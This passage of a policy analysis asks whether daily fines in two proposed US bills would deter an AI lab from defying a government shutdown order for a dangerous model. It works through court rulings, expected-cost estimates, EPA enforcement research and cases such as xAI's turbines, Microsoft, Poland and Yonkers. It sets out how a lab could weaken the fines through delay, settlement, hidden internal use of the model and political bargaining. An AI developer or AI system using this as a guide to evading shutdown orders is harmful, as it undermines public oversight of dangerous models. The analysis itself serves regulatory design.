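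Agencies can still impose some fines after *Jarkesy*. The Court distinguished, but did not overrule, *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed agency fines for breaches of workplace safety rules. Still, the Yale Journal on Regulation's *What SEC v. Jarkesy Means for the Future of Agency Adjudication* argues that the Chief Justice's opinion "seems to bury the precedent". Lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly to apply *Jarkesy*. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* describes rulings that blocked fines over adulterated tobacco products and threw out an order about advertisements for "free" tax software, while many other judges refused to extend *Jarkesy*. The article's author thinks the broad readings are mistaken, and works for a group that filed a brief supporting the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the next major case.

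In that case, *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), the Supreme Court approved one way for an agency to fine a company without a jury. The FCC had fined four mobile carriers a total of about $196 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld this procedure eight to one because the orders did not bind anyone. A carrier that refused to pay would owe nothing until the Justice Department had sued and won before a jury, which would consider the facts anew.

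The Supreme Court is also deciding whether the Labor Department needed to go to court to fine Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm, over its treatment of temporary foreign workers. The Third Circuit (2025) held that it did. The Supreme Court heard the case on November 10, 2026, and NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026) reported that the justices appeared divided. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *How a Family Farm's Fight Against H-2A Penalties Could Be a Win*, expects a ruling in early 2027. The government may win only on the narrow ground that the dispute concerns immigration, which would not help Homeland Security much with AI.

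### What these rulings mean for each bill

The Kill Switch Act, as Lieu introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets Homeland Security "assess" a fine after a hearing, but has no rules for appealing or collecting it. If the department could take the money on its own authority, the lab would argue that, like Jarkesy, it had a right to a jury trial. The government would cite *Atlas Roofing* and answer that disobeying a shutdown order is unlike any common-law claim. It might win, but the Court treated the remedy as the most important factor in *Jarkesy*, and a fine of $20 million a day is plainly a punishment.

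A safer reading is that the assessment is only a step before a lawsuit, as at the FCC. The bill supports this, since it lets the department refer violations to the Attorney General, who can sue for "appropriate relief". The bill lacks the Communications Act's explicit right to a fresh trial, but a judge who wanted to save the law could probably read one into it.

This reading would protect the fine but make delay free. At the FCC, an unpaid order carries no interest and no penalty for nonpayment, and the agency can't hold it against the company in other proceedings. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could copy these features to keep future laws constitutional, but they would seriously weaken a fine meant to compel quick obedience. A lab that defied an order for 45 days at $20 million a day would be assessed $900 million. If it earns 12 percent a year on its money,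 it would make $108 million by waiting one year for the lawsuit.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the *Jarkesy* problem because the Attorney General must sue for the fine in federal court in Washington. Under *Tull*, a jury would decide whether the lab had violated the order. The bill forbids reexamining a final order in a penalty suit, so the jury could not reconsider whether Commerce should have issued it, which should make trials shorter.

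Fines for defying a provisional order are more vulnerable to legal challenge, because most court review is barred until a final order replaces it. If Commerce let a provisional order lapse after 45 days and then sued for $450 million, the lab would have a strong argument that it was denied due process, since it could never challenge the order in court on ordinary legal grounds. Commerce could weaken that argument by issuing a final order before the provisional one lapsed, but only if it could still show an imminent catastrophic risk.

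### Whether the government would collect

Under both bills, collecting the fines would probably depend on the Justice Department. Private groups brought the Clean Water Act suits against Gwaltney and Tyson, but neither House bill lets them sue. The FRONTIER Act allows state attorneys general to sue a lab that refuses an outside assessment, but only the federal Attorney General can sue over an emergency order.

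The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department may decline such a case because it lacks resources, doubts the evidence or has other priorities. FBT Gibbons argues in *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties* that the AT&T decision makes the department's enforcement policies more important. Open defiance of an emergency order would be too prominent for the department to overlook, but that prominence also invites political bargaining. The government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, a period that always includes a presidential election, so a lab could reasonably hope that the next administration would drop the case or settle it cheaply.

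A lab still running the model could also offer to switch it off in exchange for a smaller fine. The government would have less reason to spend years in court once the model was off, and neither bill sets a minimum settlement.

The mobile carriers paid in full and then appealed, which is encouraging for regulators, but they may be the last companies to do so. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his dissent that they had believed in good faith that they had to pay, and the Court has now made clear that they did not. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, though some will still pay to avoid legal costs or damage to their reputations.

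Past cases also show how long a determined defendant can hold out.

| Case | Beginning | Later outcome | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile carriers | News reports in 2018; fines in 2024 | Supreme Court upheld the procedure in June 2026 | About 8 years from the reports, 2 from the fines |
| Jarkesy | SEC began its case in 2013 | Supreme Court ruled against the SEC in 2024 | 11 years |
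| Gwaltney | Environmental groups sued in 1984 | Appeals court sent part of the case back in 1989 | 5 years, with more to decide |
| CITGO | Oil spill in 2006 | Appeals court threw out the $6 million fine in 2013 | 7 years, before the retrial |

These cases overstate the likely delay for a lab that openly defied an order. Companies usually fight longest when the law is unclear, and most disputes end before they reach the Supreme Court. The carriers' case also included years of investigation that Commerce or Homeland Security would not need if the model were still on sale. But the law would be new, and a lab with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake could afford every appeal.

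### Estimating p and the delay

The chance that a lab pays a fine is the product of the chances of several steps leading to payment. A settlement for half the fine can be counted as a 50 percent chance of paying all of it, because a lab that cares only about money would treat the two much the same. No government has ever fined a lab for defying a shutdown order, so the ranges below are judgments informed by the cases.

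| Step | Open defiance | Hidden internal use |
|---|---|---|
| The government detects and can prove the violation | 95–100% | 20–60% |
| It pursues the fine to the end | 60–90% | 60–90% |
| The fine survives in court | 70–90% | 70–90% |
| Share of the fine left after settlement | 60–90% | 60–90% |
| Resulting value of p | 24–73% | 5–44% |
| Value of p at the middle of each range | 44% | 18% |

The range for surviving in court reflects the carriers' cases, in which two appeals courts upheld the fines and one rejected them before the Supreme Court decided the matter. A suit over a final order under the FRONTIER Act belongs near the top of that range, and a fine that Homeland Security tried to collect by itself belongs near or below the bottom. The Kill Switch Act is better at detecting hidden use because of its audit. The settlement figure is the least reliable, since the terms would depend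 on how badly the government wanted the model off. An administration that was reluctant to sue would probably also settle for less, so results near the bottom of the range are more likely than they would be if the steps were independent.

A reasonable range for the delay is two to six years, with a middle estimate of four. A two-year delay would require a prompt lawsuit and an early settlement. The four-year estimate allows one year for the investigation and any agency hearing, two for the lawsuit and trial, and one for an appeal. The six-year estimate allows for a Supreme Court case or a second trial. At a 12 percent annual return, delays of two, four and six years reduce the fine's present value to 80, 64 and 51 percent of its face value.

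For open defiance, the middle estimates imply that each dollar of fine costs the lab about 28 cents on average. The best combination of estimates gives 58 cents and the worst gives 12. In the low case of the worked example, the lab gains $5.75 million a day by defying the order. At the middle estimate, a fine of $20 million a day would cost it about $5.6 million, which is too close to that gain to tell whether the fine would deter it. A fine of $10 million a day would cost it about $2.8 million, which is too little to deter it.

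Those results hold only if officials charge the maximum. In the case of the missing quarterly reports, the judge could have fined the company $9.77 million but fined it $977,000. If Homeland Security also charged a tenth of its maximum, $2 million a day, the expected penalty for open defiance would be about $560,000.

If a lab hides its internal use of a model, each dollar of fines costs it only about 11 cents on average. The full fine of $20 million a day would cost the lab about $2.3 million a day, a third of the $7 million a day its research might lose without the model.

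## What clean air and clean water enforcement shows about fines and compliance

No AI lab has yet faced a daily penalty for defying a shutdown order, but EPA has been able to seek daily penalties from polluters under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act since the 1970s. Economists have measured how factories respond. The AI company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is now fighting a Clean Air Act suit over the gas turbines that power its data centers.

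### Maximum penalties and actual ones

A company that breaks the Clean Air Act can owe up to $124,426 per day for each violation. The Clean Water Act maximum is $68,445, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. These are the 2025 amounts. Agencies normally raise civil penalties every year in line with consumer prices, but the White House budget office (OMB) canceled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had prevented the production of October 2025 price data.

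The Kill Switch Act's $20 million a day is about 160 times the Clean Air Act maximum, and the FRONTIER Act's $10 million is about 80 times. If either bill passed, its maximum would presumably rise with inflation too. But the 2025 inflation increase was 2.6 percent, while Anthropic's daily revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, so these increases would barely slow the fine's decline relative to a lab's sales.

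EPA faces a second limit when it imposes a fine through its own hearings. Under the Clean Air Act, it can normally seek no more than $472,901 per case unless it and the Justice Department agree to a larger fine. That cap equals less than four days of fines at the court maximum.

Most companies pay far less than the law allows. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases under all its laws and assessed over $652 million in civil penalties (EPA 2026). The average was about $307,000 per case, which equals two and a half days of fines at the Clean Air Act maximum, and a few large cases raise that average. EDGI, a research group that tracks federal environmental data, found that 71 percent of the cases EPA both began and settled in the first year of the second Trump administration ended with no penalty. Cases that open and close within a year are probably simpler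 than most, so the share with no penalty may be lower among serious violations.

The largest penalties come from counting vehicles or barrels of oil rather than days. In 2024 the engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion, the Clean Air Act record, over emission controls on nearly a million pickup trucks. The Act allows a separate penalty for each vehicle. BP's $5.5 billion penalty for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Clean Water Act record, depended on the number of barrels spilled. A lab that paid $20 million a day would pass the Cummins penalty after 84 days and match BP's after 275.

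EPA and its critics disagree about the recent trend. EPA says its 2,127 cases are the most in nine years, and Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* reports that the agency also carried out 8,300 inspections, the second-highest number in eight years. But EDGI's *Making America Polluted Again* (2026) found that enforcement in 2025 fell under almost all the laws EPA administers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* agrees that EPA opened and closed more administrative cases, but adds that the penalties were much lighter and that EPA concluded historically few court cases. It doubts that the low number of court cases is due to a new administration settling in, because 2009, President Obama's first year, was one of the best years for concluded court cases.

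Both accounts can be true, since an agency can close more cases by settling small ones for low penalties. The fiscal year also began almost four months before the change of president. According to Inside Climate News, EPA and the Justice Department announced a large penalty against the truck maker Hino Motors five days before the inauguration.

For a frontier lab, the number of lawsuits matters more than the number of cases closed, because both House bills would probably depend on the Justice Department to collect fines. The department filed only 16 suits on EPA's behalf in 2025, according to an Environmental Integrity Project count reported in Briefly's *Trump's EPA issues record low legal actions against polluters, watchdog group finds*. That was 76 percent fewer than in President Biden's first year and 81 percent fewer than in President Trump's first year, 2017. At least a third of the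 lawyers in the department's environment division left during 2025. Staff losses like these can make a fine much less effective even if the law stays the same.

### How factories respond to inspections and fines

In *Effectiveness of the EPA's Regulatory Enforcement* (1990), Wesley Magat and Kip Viscusi made one of the first careful measurements of how inspections affect pollution. They followed 77 American pulp and paper mills quarter by quarter in the early 1980s. Such mills release organic waste that uses up the oxygen in rivers as it decays. After an inspection, a mill's discharges of this waste fell by about 20 percent, and the mill reported its discharges more regularly.

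The effect of inspections on pollution is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit the mills they already suspect. Inspected mills might therefore pollute more than others even if inspections reduce pollution. Magat and Viscusi reduced this problem by comparing a mill's discharges with its inspections in earlier quarters.

Inspections work partly because they may lead to a fine. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward examined fines directly in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), using monthly records from 217 large mills in 23 states in the 1990s. When a state's regulators fined one mill, the share of monthly readings over the pollution limit fell by about two-thirds across the state over the following year.

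Most of that improvement came from mills that had not been fined. They reacted almost as strongly as the fined mill, presumably because they had learned that their regulator was willing to fine. In the deterrence test, this means one fine raised the value of p that every other mill in the state used in its decisions. Warning letters and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

In their 2011 review of this literature, *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, Wayne Gray and Shimshack concluded that inspections and penalties substantially reduce later violations at the plants concerned and at others nearby. Some plants that already met their limits cut pollution further. That makes sense because discharges fluctuate, so a manager who fears a fine will aim well below the limit. Much of the evidence came from large plants in a few industries, such as paper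 and steel, whose pollution is relatively easy to measure.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, roughly doubled inspections at a random half of 960 factories. The inspectors found more violations, but the regulator punished few additional factories and average pollution hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme polluters, most of whom it was already finding without the extra inspections. Better detection of hidden model use would likewise do little to improve compliance if Homeland Security seldom followed it with a fine.

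How the regulator treats repeat offenders also matters. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA designates plants with serious or repeated violations as high-priority violators, then inspects them more and fines them more heavily until they fix all outstanding violations. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer studied this system in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), using records of industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. They built a model in which each plant decides every quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment, and estimated from the plants' behavior how burdensome investment, fines and high-priority status were to them.

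In a simulation where the regulator collected the same total in fines but ignored each plant's history, damage from pollution rose by 164 percent. Under the real system, most plants invest in cutting pollution before they reach the heavy fines, so the threat changes behavior at little cost. The 164 percent figure depends on the model being roughly right about how plants think ahead. Still, the result suggests that a regulator can prevent far more damage with the same total in fines by concentrating them on plants that keep breaking the rules.

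### Why companies comply when fines are rare

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington noted that inspectors rarely visited most American polluters and seldom fined the violators they found, yet companies seemed to comply most of the time. If that is typical, a shutdown order might work even with a fine that fails the deterrence test.

Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat companies differently according to their records. Suppose inspectors visit ordinary plants once every ten quarters on average and never fine them, but put any violator they find on a watch list. They visit listed plants once every two quarters on average. At each visit, a listed plant pays $10,000 if it is still breaking the rule and returns to the ordinary group if it is obeying.

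A plant that always broke the rule would end up on the list permanently and pay an average of $5,000 a quarter in fines. If it obeyed only while on the list, it would break the rule for about ten quarters and then obey for two. If obeying costs $24,000 a quarter, those two quarters cost $48,000, or an average of $4,000 over all twelve. The plant would therefore obey while on the list, although obeying for a quarter costs almost five times the expected fine. It would never obey without a lenient group to return to, and even with one it would obey only a sixth of the time.

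A shutdown order gives the regulator little of this leverage. A polluter that obeys gets lighter treatment later, but a lab that obeys may stay shut down until the order ends. The regulator could instead reward the lab with fewer audits of its other models or faster approval to restart. These rewards might matter to a lab that loses $5.75 million a day in the low case, but they seem unlikely to make up for the $28 million a day in the middle case.

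Another explanation, proposed by Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman in *Regulatory Dealing* (1999), is that an agency may overlook a violation at one of a company's plants in return for better compliance at another. A frontier lab has several models and might make similar bargains, but a government that believed one of them could cause a catastrophe would have no good reason to overlook a violation involving that model in return for better compliance on the others.

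Companies may also fear for their reputations. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly tested this in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), which covered 478 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell when the violations came to light, but by roughly the amount of the legal penalties. Investors apparently expected little further loss from angry customers. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a lab would lose much business by defying a shutdown order, though the comparison isn't exact. People who buy electricity or paper seldom know who polluted to make it, whereas a bank that runs its software on a suspended model would have to worry about losing access to it.

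The simplest explanation is that the puzzle is partly an illusion. Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle examined Norwegian enforcement records in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006). The records show the infrequent inspections, few fines and few serious violations that Harrington described, but regulators had credibly threatened serious violators with harsh sanctions. They enforced the rules weakly against minor violations, which were common. Companies therefore mostly did what the deterrence test predicts.

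This last account seems the most relevant to a lab. Harrington's puzzle arose where rules are often cheap to follow and regulators and firms deal with each other for decades. It is little reason for a government to expect a lab to obey an expensive order when the fine is clearly smaller than the gain from disobeying.

### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The dispute over xAI's power supply is among the closest pollution parallels to a lab defying a shutdown order. The company needed electricity for its Colossus data centers faster than it could build permanent power plants, so it ran gas turbines without air permits, first in Memphis, Tennessee, and then across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

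The NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed its *Complaint* (2026) in federal court in Mississippi on April 14. According to the complaint, xAI and a subsidiary had 16 turbines at the first Memphis site by August 2024 and 35 by the following March, with a capacity of 421 megawatts. The subsidiary eventually obtained a permit for a different set of turbines. Brent Mayo, an xAI executive, told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at that site.

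The suit concerns Southaven, where the NAACP says xAI installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025. They could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. A permit would have required the best available pollution controls. The NAACP claims that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech built and ran the plant without a state permit, lacked the federal permit for a major source of pollution, and broke the rules on toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde. It wants the court to stop the turbines until the companies comply and to fine them up to $124,426 per day per violation.

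xAI's main answer is that it had permission. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines were exempt as "mobile" sources, because they would stay on trailers and remain for no more than 12 months. The NAACP replies that federal rules treat a turbine as stationary unless it moves while working, even if it sits on a trailer. EPA took a similar view in January 2026, when it confirmed that large turbines like these need permits, according to SELC (2026), the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP.

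The company also argued that the NAACP had no standing to sue (Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)). It added that suits by private groups under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. It has responded to the health claims by saying that local air quality "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards" (Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026)). The NAACP disputes this, citing ozone readings above the federal standard in Memphis and the county around Southaven.

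If a court found one violation a day under each of the three claims, the maximum fine would be $373,278 a day. From August 1, 2025, when the first turbines arrived, to December 5, 2026, that comes to about $183 million. The total would be lower if the court started counting later for some claims or treated the three as one. The court is unlikely to count each of the 27 turbines separately, because the NAACP treats the whole plant as a single source of pollution, but doing so would raise the maximum to about $10.1 million a day, almost exactly the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

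By a rough estimate, $373,278 a day is small compared with what the electricity is worth. The 27 turbines can generate 495 megawatts. If an AI chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, and rents for $2 an hour, the plant could power 330,000 chips, which would bring in about $16 million a day. The maximum fine would be 2.4 percent of that revenue, or about three cents per kilowatt-hour at full output. xAI's true gain was smaller, because it had to buy fuel and might have found some of the power elsewhere. But even if xAI expected to pay in full at once, the fine would outweigh the gain only if the gain were less than one-fortieth of that revenue.

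The company kept adding turbines after the NAACP sued. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists 69 turbines with their arrival dates. Thirty-two arrived after the suit, and they account for about 900 of the 1,700 megawatts. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, agreed on April 30 to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and related equipment, on top of $925 million of purchases it had arranged earlier in the year (Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*).

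In the same filing, SpaceX told investors that injunctions or the loss of permits "would adversely affect our AI business", as quoted in *Musk's xAI is being sued over its data center generators* (2026). It had also accrued $399 million for litigation losses across the company, more than twice the $183 million maximum. A court order to stop threatened its data centers more than the fines did. The NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction in May and was still seeking it in July, according to MLex's *NAACP pushes for injunction against xAI's use of gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026).

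Mississippi responded mildly, with an order on July 30 that sets no fine. In it, the state and MZX Tech agreed that running the turbines without permits had not violated state rules. The company promised to add no more turbines after July 15 and to retire the last of them by July 14, 2027, as it brings a permitted plant into service. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that the state also let 13 turbines run past their original 12-month limit, three of them by as much as five months. If the company breaks the order's conditions for a turbine, that turbine loses its exemption and needs a permit.

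In June the Justice Department went further and asked the court to dismiss the case, with support from Mississippi's governor and the Defense Department's chief AI officer. The court refused on October 19. The government had also appealed over its request to join the suit and wanted the case paused. xAI supported the pause in a brief on October 12, telling the appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations" (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026)).

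*xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that Congress may let private groups sue for penalties. She accepted that the state had given xAI notice of its view, but held that the court was not bound by that view. The case now goes forward, and the judge has yet to decide on a penalty. xAI can argue that it relied on the state's letter in good faith, which is a reason for a smaller penalty under the Clean Air Act.

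### What carries over to a shutdown order

The studies of paper mills measured violations that are mostly small, frequent and partly accidental. For example, a mill might exceed its limit for a few days because a pump fails or heavy rain overloads a treatment pond. A manager who fears a fine can improve maintenance, which costs little compared with the mill's sales. Defying a shutdown order, by contrast, would be a single deliberate decision by a company's leaders. In the middle case, defiance for the 45 days of a provisional order is worth $1.24 billion, about 4,000 times the average EPA penalty in 2025.

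Pollution fines also have a different goal from fines for defying a shutdown order. A 20 percent cut in discharges is a good result for a river, but a lab that served a dangerous model to 20 percent fewer customers would still be violating its order, and the risk might be almost as large as before. Evidence that fines reduce pollution on average therefore can't show that a fine would make a lab stop completely.

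The finding about regulators' reputations is more useful. There are only a few frontier labs, and each would know within hours if the government had fined another. But on the middle estimate, a lab would not pay a fine for defying an order until four years later, which is too late to influence the next lab that receives an order. Regulators could build a reputation sooner by enforcing the bills' routine duties, such as reporting incidents. If they collected those smaller fines promptly, labs would have more reason to expect prompt fines for defying an emergency order. EPA ended 71 percent of its quick cases without a penalty, and if regulators waived the smaller fines that often, labs would expect to escape the larger ones too.

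EPA's recent record also supports lowering the estimate of p modestly. The middle estimate for open defiance assumed a 75 percent chance that the government would pursue the fine to the end. A collapse in routine lawsuits doesn't prove that the government would ignore open defiance, but it shows how quickly priorities can change after an election. If that chance is 60 percent, the bottom of the range, p falls from 44 to 35 percent, and each dollar of fine costs the lab about 22 cents after four years' delay. A fine of $20 million a day would then cost the lab about $4.5 million a day, less than the $5.75 million it gains even in the low case.

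The xAI case is closer to a lab's situation because the decision was deliberate and the electricity was worth far more than the fine. As the deterrence test predicts, the company kept adding turbines while the possible penalties mounted. However, nobody had ordered it to stop, and its state regulator had told it in writing that it needed no permit. A lab named in a federal shutdown order would have much less room for that defense. Some companies that exploit a doubtful exemption would still obey a direct order.

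Political support for xAI may be the most worrying part of the case for anyone relying on daily fines. The Justice Department sided with the company even though, on EPA's own reading of the law, its turbines needed permits. With a shutdown order, the government would start out opposing the lab because it would have issued the order. But the Defense Department might depend on the model and want it kept running. The claim against xAI survived the Justice Department's opposition only because the Clean Air Act lets private groups sue for penalties, and neither House bill allows such suits.

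## Firms and governments that defied orders while daily fines ran

In a handful of cases, an authority gave a company or government a clear order and charged it more the longer it disobeyed. Most of these charges were coercive fines, which run until the target obeys and are meant to compel rather than punish. One target gave in before the fine began, while others held out for well over a year. xAI is not among these cases because nobody had ordered it to stop when it kept adding turbines.

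### Microsoft and Apple

In March 2004 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ruled that Microsoft had abused its dominant position. It fined the company €497 million and ordered it to give rivals the technical documentation they needed to make their servers work fully with Windows. Microsoft appealed, but according to The Register's *Commission beats Microsoft with €280m stick* (2006), a judge ruled that it had to comply while the appeal was pending.

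In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million, counting from December 16, 2005. The NZ Herald breaks this down as 187 days at €1.5 million a day. The Commission could have charged €2 million a day. Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, said she wanted to do no more than was necessary to make Microsoft comply, and warned that the rate would rise to €3 million at the end of July (The Irish Times' *EU fines Microsoft €280m*). Microsoft's revenue was $44.3 billion in the year to June 2006, or $121 million a day, so the daily fine was about 1.6 percent of revenue.

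Microsoft remained in breach for another 16 months, by then because it charged rivals unreasonable prices for the documentation, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes €899 million penalty on Microsoft for non-compliance* (2008). The law firm CMS says the second penalty covered June 21, 2006 to October 21, 2007. It averaged €1.8 million a day, well below the rate Kroes had threatened. The breach ended a month after Microsoft lost its main appeal and announced that it would not appeal further. A court later reduced the second penalty to €860 million because the Commission had allowed some of Microsoft's restrictions for a time (Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced* (2012)). In all, Microsoft owed €1.14 billion for 675 days of noncompliance.

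Apple's case was much smaller. In August 2021 the Dutch competition regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), ordered Apple to let dating apps in the Netherlands use other payment systems. That December a judge suspended part of the order and limited the penalty to €5 million a week, up to a total of €50 million.

The fines began in January 2022. Apple announced changes that month, but ACM found that app makers could so far only register their "interest" in using another payment system. Apple also seemed to be making them choose between using another system inside the app and directing customers to one outside it, though the order entitled them to both. The fines continued for ten weeks. Competition Policy International reports that Apple sent a new proposal just as the tenth fine brought the total to the maximum. ACM later accepted that the company complied.

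The fine was less than 0.1 percent of Apple's worldwide revenue, but it was probably much more than Apple earned from these apps. Apple's commission was at most 30 percent, so to earn €5 million a week, it would have needed dating apps to make about €867 million a year in sales through its Dutch store, or roughly €50 for every person in the country. If Apple had cared only about that income, it would have obeyed at once. It was presumably protecting its much larger app business elsewhere, since other regulators were examining the same rules and could have cited a Dutch precedent.

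A lab facing the first shutdown order might reason the same way. If it expected that obeying quickly would invite more orders, it would gain more from defiance than the day's sales.

Apple's timing is harder to explain with the deterrence test. Once the fines reached €50 million, another week of defiance added no fine under that order. But the regulator, ACM, could have issued a second order with a new fine. ACM said in *Apple changes unfair conditions, allows alternative payments methods in dating apps* that Apple's compliance had made a new order unnecessary.

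The Dutch dispute resumed on June 16, 2025, when a Rotterdam court upheld almost all of the original decision, including the suspended part, which concerned Apple's commission. Apple had six weeks to change the commission or risk fines of another €5 million a week, again up to €50 million. Despite winning, ACM then postponed enforcement until six weeks after a ruling from the country's highest administrative court, because the European Commission was discussing the same fees with Apple.

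### Poland and the Turów mine

Poland ignored a daily fine for as long as it ran, and the EU collected the money only afterward. On May 21, 2021, the vice-president of the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining lignite, a soft brown coal, at Turów near the Czech border while the court considered a Czech complaint. Polish officials made clear they would not comply, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The mine supplied a power plant that produced 7 percent of Poland's electricity, and the government argued that the country's energy security depended on it (Notes from Poland (2024)).

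The Czech government asked for a fine of €5 million a day. Feore's *Poland ordered to pay the European Commission half a million euro* reports that the court set it at €500,000 a day on September 20, 2021. The fine ran for 137 days, until the two governments settled in February 2022, and totaled €68.5 million. Mining continued throughout, and Poland refused to pay. After the settlement, the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland.

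The court had set the fine far too low to outweigh the consequences of closing the mine, which would have meant replacing the plant's power and sending miners home. The €500,000 a day added only about 1.5 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour from the plant and was less than 0.2 percent of the Polish central government's revenue.

Poland argued that the settlement had canceled the debt. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026) explains that a judge can lift a daily penalty for the future, but neither a judge nor the parties can cancel what is already due. A similar rule in the United States would stop a lab from defying an order for a month in the hope of negotiating the fines away. But the EU court did not rule on this until four years after the mine dispute ended, so Poland may well have expected to escape payment when it decided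 to keep mining.

Poland also defied an order over changes to its courts, despite a larger fine. In October 2021 the Court of Justice fined it €1 million a day for failing to carry out interim measures. The court halved the rate from April 21, 2023, after Poland changed its law, and the fine ended with the final judgment that June. For the last 11 months alone, the Commission recovered about €320.2 million, again deducting it from Poland's EU funding. The EU eventually collected in both Polish cases, but the fines were too small to change the government's mind quickly.

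### Fines that doubled in Yonkers and at Yahoo

Yonkers, a city just north of New York City, gave in after about two weeks of fines that doubled every day. In 1985 a federal judge, Leonard Sand, found that the city had deliberately segregated its housing. In January 1988 the city council agreed to pass an ordinance encouraging subsidized housing in white neighborhoods, as part of a consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce). It then refused to pass the ordinance.

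On July 26 Sand gave the council until August 1 to comply. After that the city would owe $100 for the first day, and the fine would double each day. Each council member who voted no would owe $500 a day and could go to jail from August 10. The council still voted no, four to three.

Under this schedule the city's total debt after n days is

$100 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The fines total $12,700 after seven days, which is what Yonkers had paid when an appeals court suspended them (Los Angeles Times' *Crippling Fines to Resume*). They total $1.6 million after 14 days and $419 million after 22 days, more than the city's annual budget of $337 million. Justice Thurgood Marshall put the total after 28 days at more than $26 billion in his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Spallone v. U.S.*

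The appeals court upheld the fines on August 26 but limited the city's to $1 million a day, still more than the city's average daily budget of $923,000. The Supreme Court then suspended the personal fines but refused to suspend the city's. The city's emergency financial plan required it to close every public library and park and lay off about 447 employees, and another 1,100 would have lost their jobs in the next four weeks. On September 9 the council passed the ordinance by five votes to two.

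Two of the four holdouts had changed their votes while their personal fines were suspended, which suggests that the city's fine moved them. In *Spallone v. United States* (1990), a five-to-four majority of the U.S. Supreme Court took the same view and reversed the personal fines, holding that Sand should have tried fining the city alone first. Justice William Brennan objected that the council members were the "true source of the impasse" and that Sand knew best how to move them.

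The four were also under pressure from a state board that oversaw the city's finances. It had frozen discretionary spending and threatened them with criminal charges if the fines resumed. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reports that the four later voted to pay their own legal bills with about $300,000 of city money.

The fines secured a vote, but the housing took much longer. The parties did not reach a final settlement until 2007, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Yonkers*. A shutdown order is easier to enforce in this respect because a lab can carry it out alone in a day.

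Yahoo obeyed before any fine started. In 2007 the U.S. government directed the company to hand over communications of people outside the United States without individual warrants, and Yahoo refused to do so without a court order. The secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued one on April 25, 2008, and Yahoo asked the court to suspend it during an appeal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014), filed in May 2008 and released six years later, proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if Yahoo still refused 24 hours after losing that request.

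The court refused to suspend the order. Yahoo filed a compliance report on May 14, five days after the government's motion, according to the docket in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Directives to Yahoo Inc* (2014). Yahoo handed over the data while it continued its appeal, which it lost.

The opening rate was about 1.3 percent of Yahoo's daily revenue, a smaller share than Microsoft's fine. But Techdirt's *More Yahoo vs. The NSA* estimates the fines at more than $25 million for the first month and $400 million for the second. By the end of week 12, the total would have equaled Yahoo's 2008 revenue of $7.2 billion, according to a Washington Post report in the NZ Herald.

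The threat of daily fines may not fully explain why Yahoo complied. Yahoo had asked for a court order and received one, and many companies would obey at that point without being threatened. Yahoo also stood to lose little direct income by handing over the data.

### Brazil's block on X

In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, combined fines against X, Elon Musk's social network, with measures that did not depend on the company's cooperation. He had ordered X to block certain accounts during an investigation into hate speech and misinformation. X did not comply and withdrew its legal representatives from Brazil. It then missed a 24-hour deadline to appoint a new one.

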